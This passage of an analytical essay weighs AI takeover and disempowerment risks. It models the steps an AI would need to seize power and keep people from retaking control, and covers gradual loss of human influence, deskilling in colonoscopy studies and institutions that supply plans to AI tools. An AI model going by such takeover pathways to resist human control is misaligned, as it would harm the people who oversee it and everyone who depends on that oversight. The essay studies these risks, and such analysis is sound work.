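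They also warn that blocking one step makes a particular pathway safer, but there may be other pathways, and several may depend on the same weak point. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose taking power requires five steps and the machine has a 50% chance of completing each one. If any failure ends the attempt, the chance of success is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If there are ten separate routes of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰, or about 27%.

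However, the routes would probably share some steps. A machine might get its first foothold by hacking, fraud or honest trade, but it would eventually have to keep its hardware running and prevent people from taking back control. Suppose the ten routes differ in their first three steps and share these last two. The chance that the machine completes the first three steps on at least one route is 1 − (1 − 0.5³)¹⁰, or about 74%. Multiplying by 0.5² for the shared steps gives about 18%.

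| Situation | Chance that the machine succeeds |
|---|---|
| One route | 3% |
| Ten separate routes | 27% |
| Ten routes with the last two steps in common | 18% |
| The same, after people close five of the routes | 12% |
| The same ten routes, after people cut one shared step to 10% | 4% |

When all the routes share their last two steps, adding more routes could not raise the chance above 25%. Making one of the shared steps much harder therefore helps more than closing half of the routes.

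The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is unlikely. An early failure might alert people and make the remaining routes harder, so the true figures for ten routes could be lower.

But wrongly assuming that the steps are independent can also make a single chain look much safer than it is. Suppose a chain has five steps, and we think the machine is equally likely to be strong, completing each step 90% of the time, or weak, completing each step 10% of the time. Each step then looks like a 50% chance to us, and multiplying the five together gives about 3%. But the chance that the machine completes all five is about 30%, because success at the early steps suggests that it is strong and will probably complete the later ones too.

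The objection that every step must succeed is therefore a good one against a detailed story of how machines take over, such as Yudkowsky's about an AI that designs molecules. It is weaker against Karnofsky's general claim that machines could find some way. He lists several methods AIs could use to find a safe place to run, so that his case doesn't depend on any one of them. Whichever method they used, the AIs would still have to hold out against everybody who tried to take back control, and he gives much less detail about that.

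With present machines and defences, no AI system has come close to completing these shared steps. None is known to have held a network against a determined owner, and none can maintain its own hardware. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest comparing what AI can do with people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt it. They point out that a growing gap between the two doesn't prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have had a margin to begin with. Even a steady gap may already be too wide for people to be safe.

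## Could people lose power to machines that seek nothing?

If machines never have general intelligence or a will, and never even behave as if they wanted power, people might still lose control of their future. This could happen because people forget how to do what machines do for them, or because companies and governments stop needing people. Fjelland, who accepts that AGI is impossible, means losses of this kind, not a literal takeover, when he says that computers may rule the world.

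### Skills that nobody practises

Fjelland's main example is what he calls the "degeneration effect", the tendency of skills to decay when people stop practising them. He illustrates it with two accidents from Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage*. In one of them, in February 2009 (Fjelland's paper misprints the year as 1989), an airliner from Newark was approaching Buffalo on autopilot when a signal warned that it was losing lift. The autopilot switched itself off, as designed, and the captain took over. He should have pushed the controls forward to gain speed, but he pulled them back, which slowed the plane further. It crashed into a house, and everyone on board died.

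The other accident involved the *Royal Majesty*, a passenger ship sailing from Bermuda to Boston in 1995. About an hour into the voyage, its satellite antenna developed a fault. The navigation system kept giving positions, but they were wrong, and the crew sailed for thirty hours without noticing. The officer on duty did not see an important buoy, but trusted the equipment too much to report this. The ship ran onto a sandbank, though nobody was hurt.

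Only the airliner accident looks like a loss of skill, and even there the captain may have panicked or never have learned the manoeuvre well. The ship's officers presumably still knew how to navigate but had stopped checking.

The air crash shows a problem with taking comfort from the critics' argument, because the limits of machines can themselves be dangerous. The autopilot handed over control when something unusual happened. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that machines fail in new situations, people will have to take over in the hardest moments, possibly after years without practice.

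### Doctors with the software switched off

Medicine offers a better test, because researchers can follow the same doctors before and after they start using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examine the colon with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

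The result is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the software may not have caused it either. The centres carried out more examinations in the second period (1,382, up from 795) because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), warns that the heavier workload might explain the result. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination also barely changed.

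The doctors in this group had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to lose a skill after that long. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on the software become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, they resemble the ship's officers more than people who have forgotten their trade.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

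| Doctors | Before the software | Using the software | Without it, but using it on other days | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not studied |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not studied | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not studied | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Both results could be right if unaided performance drops while doctors are using the software and recovers after they stop. The trial could also have missed a modest loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the experience doctors gain over several years may hide a loss caused by the software.

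Other evidence is limited. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report that beginners who trained with such software later did better examinations, but the study included only six doctors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews AI in diagnosis and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on it does not show how large or lasting the effects are.

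A decline in one skill may also be acceptable if it allows improvement elsewhere. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, suggest that doctors who spend less effort spotting growths may pay more attention to examining the whole colon and deciding what to do next. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the software off and separate records of performance with and without it. In a reply published alongside the letter, the Polish researchers said they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

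These doctors did not lose power, but their loss of skill matters for disempowerment because people need skills to take a task back from a machine. An individual who is out of practice can usually recover, but a profession recovers less easily. If every new doctor learned only with the software and the older ones retired, a hospital that switched it off would have nobody to teach doctors how to work without it.

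### Systems that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger loss that also requires no machine to seek power. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people's interests as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible influence may matter more. None of these systems can run without people's work and cooperation, so each has to keep people reasonably able and willing to take part.

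Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and people have money mainly because companies need their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI did the work, less money would reach workers. Companies would then have less reason to make what workers wanted, and strikes would put little pressure on employers who no longer needed those workers.

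Culture depends on people in a different way, because ideas have so far needed human minds to spread. An idea that ruined the communities that held it therefore tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on much of what people read. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, later models learned from the posts, and models from other companies can now reproduce the same character after a few lines of prompting.

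The state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave governments a reason to provide schools and extend political rights, and that investment in education helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and could use machines for policing would need its citizens much less. They might still be able to vote, but the government would lose less by ignoring the results.

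Competition drives the change, because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't. Changes in one system also affect the others, since companies that grow rich from automation can spend money to influence laws and public opinion. The degeneration effect could begin even before machines can do the work well, because neither employers nor students want to invest in skills that machines may soon replace.

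Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of lost power. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or become richer while their influence shrinks. Their paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who can now make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford even necessities such as land and energy, because AI-run businesses outbid them.

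In both cases, many systems and institutions produce the result together, so a search for one dangerous machine would miss it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent behind it.

### How much work would machines have to take over?

This argument may depend on something close to AGI, though not on a machine with a will. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI could become better than people at virtually any cognitive task. Landgrebe and Smith say this is impossible. If they are right, some work will always require people, and those who can do it will keep some bargaining power. Their wages might rise as machines make everything else cheaper.

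Anyone who grants the critics' premise therefore has to show that replacing only some human labour would be enough for people to lose power. Oil offers a rough comparison. A government with plenty of oil can depend less on taxing its citizens, and several oil-rich governments allow their citizens little say. The tie between rulers and citizens can evidently weaken without a general replacement for human labour. But Norway has both oil and free elections, so the outcome also depends on the institutions a country already has. Rulers with oil also still need police, soldiers and clerks, so narrow AI would weaken the tie more than oil does only if it replaced many of those people.

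People's influence also depends on which jobs remain. Landgrebe and Smith's examples of work that machines can't do include looking after young children. Society couldn't do without that work, but a strike by carers would harm families first and might hardly inconvenience a government. A few thousand engineers who kept the power stations running would have far more influence. Permanent limits on what machines can do might therefore protect some people's influence but not most people's.

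Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out opposition. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, so the society they describe slides towards catastrophe without seriously resisting. He sees this as technological determinism, the same outlook that Fjelland finds troubling in Silicon Valley. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

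The objection is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the change and coordinate to stop it. They answer that people might not, since those who profit from the change would use their growing wealth to prevent it. But this shows only that resistance could fail. People would have the most power to resist at the beginning, while companies and governments still needed them, so the scenario requires that they either don't resist then or resist and fail.

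Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause social upheaval, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin a sound one by withdrawing their money. By the same reasoning, a forecast of disempowerment could lead people to oppose and prevent it, or convince them that opposition is useless.

### People can supply the plan

Carlsmith's APS systems combine advanced capabilities with planning and an understanding of power. A machine may not need to plan or understand power if the people around it do. An intelligence agency could have a program that breaks into networks better than anyone else but does nothing until it receives a target. The agency's staff would choose the targets, decide when to act and when to hide, and protect the program from interference. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was a simple tool of this kind. It did not understand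 its purpose, and people spent years gathering intelligence and planning the attack.

This danger calls for different remedies from the one Carlsmith describes, even if the staff and the program together have all three of his properties. Giving the program better aims would achieve nothing, since the aims belong to the agency, but laws and controls on access would help because they work on people. The staff also have to communicate and move money, which leaves traces, and they can direct only a limited number of programs at once. Any of them might refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

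That last weakness has always limited small groups that wanted to rule, because they needed informers, soldiers and officials who could desert them. Programs that replaced most of these helpers would remove much of the limit, so this danger grows as the dependence described by Kulveit and colleagues declines. Surveillance is probably the easiest part to automate. Building machines that could occupy a hostile city without human soldiers is much harder, and the critics' doubts about unfamiliar situations have some force there.

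An institution can also supply the planning even if nobody in it wants to dominate. A benefits office might use one program to choose which claims to investigate and another to suspend payments. The managers want to reduce fraud, and the programmers want to meet a deadline. Claimants could end up unable to get a decision explained or reversed, though nobody intended that. If many offices worked like this, people could lose a good deal of control over their lives, and there would be no single ruler they could remove to get it back.

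### When harm is easy to correct

Carlsmith focuses on machines that seek power partly because harm from other machines is easier to notice and correct. A machine that wants nothing won't hide its mistakes or stop anyone from switching it off. This is a good reason to worry less about the Polish software, which a hospital can turn off.

The reassurance assumes that people notice the problem. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had thirty hours to correct their course, and the faulty equipment would not have stopped them, but they did not notice the error. Relative disempowerment could be harder to notice, because people might be getting richer and ordinary economic statistics would look excellent. Someone would have to measure how much influence people still had over decisions, just as van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure what doctors can do unaided.

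It also assumes that those who notice have a reason to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty competing firms can each save $3 million a year by automating their management. Each firm that does so costs every firm, itself included, $0.25 million a year, perhaps because customers have lost their jobs. A firm therefore gains $2.75 million by automating, whatever the others do. If all twenty automate, each saves $3 million but loses $5 million, which leaves it $2 million worse off, and a firm that then stopped automating on its own would lose a further $2.75 million.

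A law that applied to all twenty firms would solve the problem, and the machines wouldn't oppose it. In this example the firms should welcome it too. But if the losses fell on workers instead, each firm would be $3 million better off and would have a reason to lobby against the law.

Finally, people have to be able to do without the machines. A country that had automated its tax collection and hospital administration, and let the old skills disappear, could still switch the programs off, but it would then need years to train people to do the work. The longer it waited, the harder turning back would be.

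Whether any of this amounts to disempowerment depends on how long it lasts and how many people it affects. Losing a medical skill is serious but, on present evidence, reversible. Permanent rule by a small group with very capable machines would count as disempowerment. So would a gradual loss of influence that people could never reverse, even if they lived comfortably.

That condition is the hardest to establish if machines really seek nothing. Humanity could in principle agree to shut them down, so they would not be prepotent in Critch and Krueger's sense. But such an agreement might require such large sacrifices, and be so hard to reach, that it never happens. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that people's influence could shrink greatly without any machine trying to reduce it. Their reasons for thinking that people could not regain it are weaker, especially if the critics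 are right that the economy will always need some human work.
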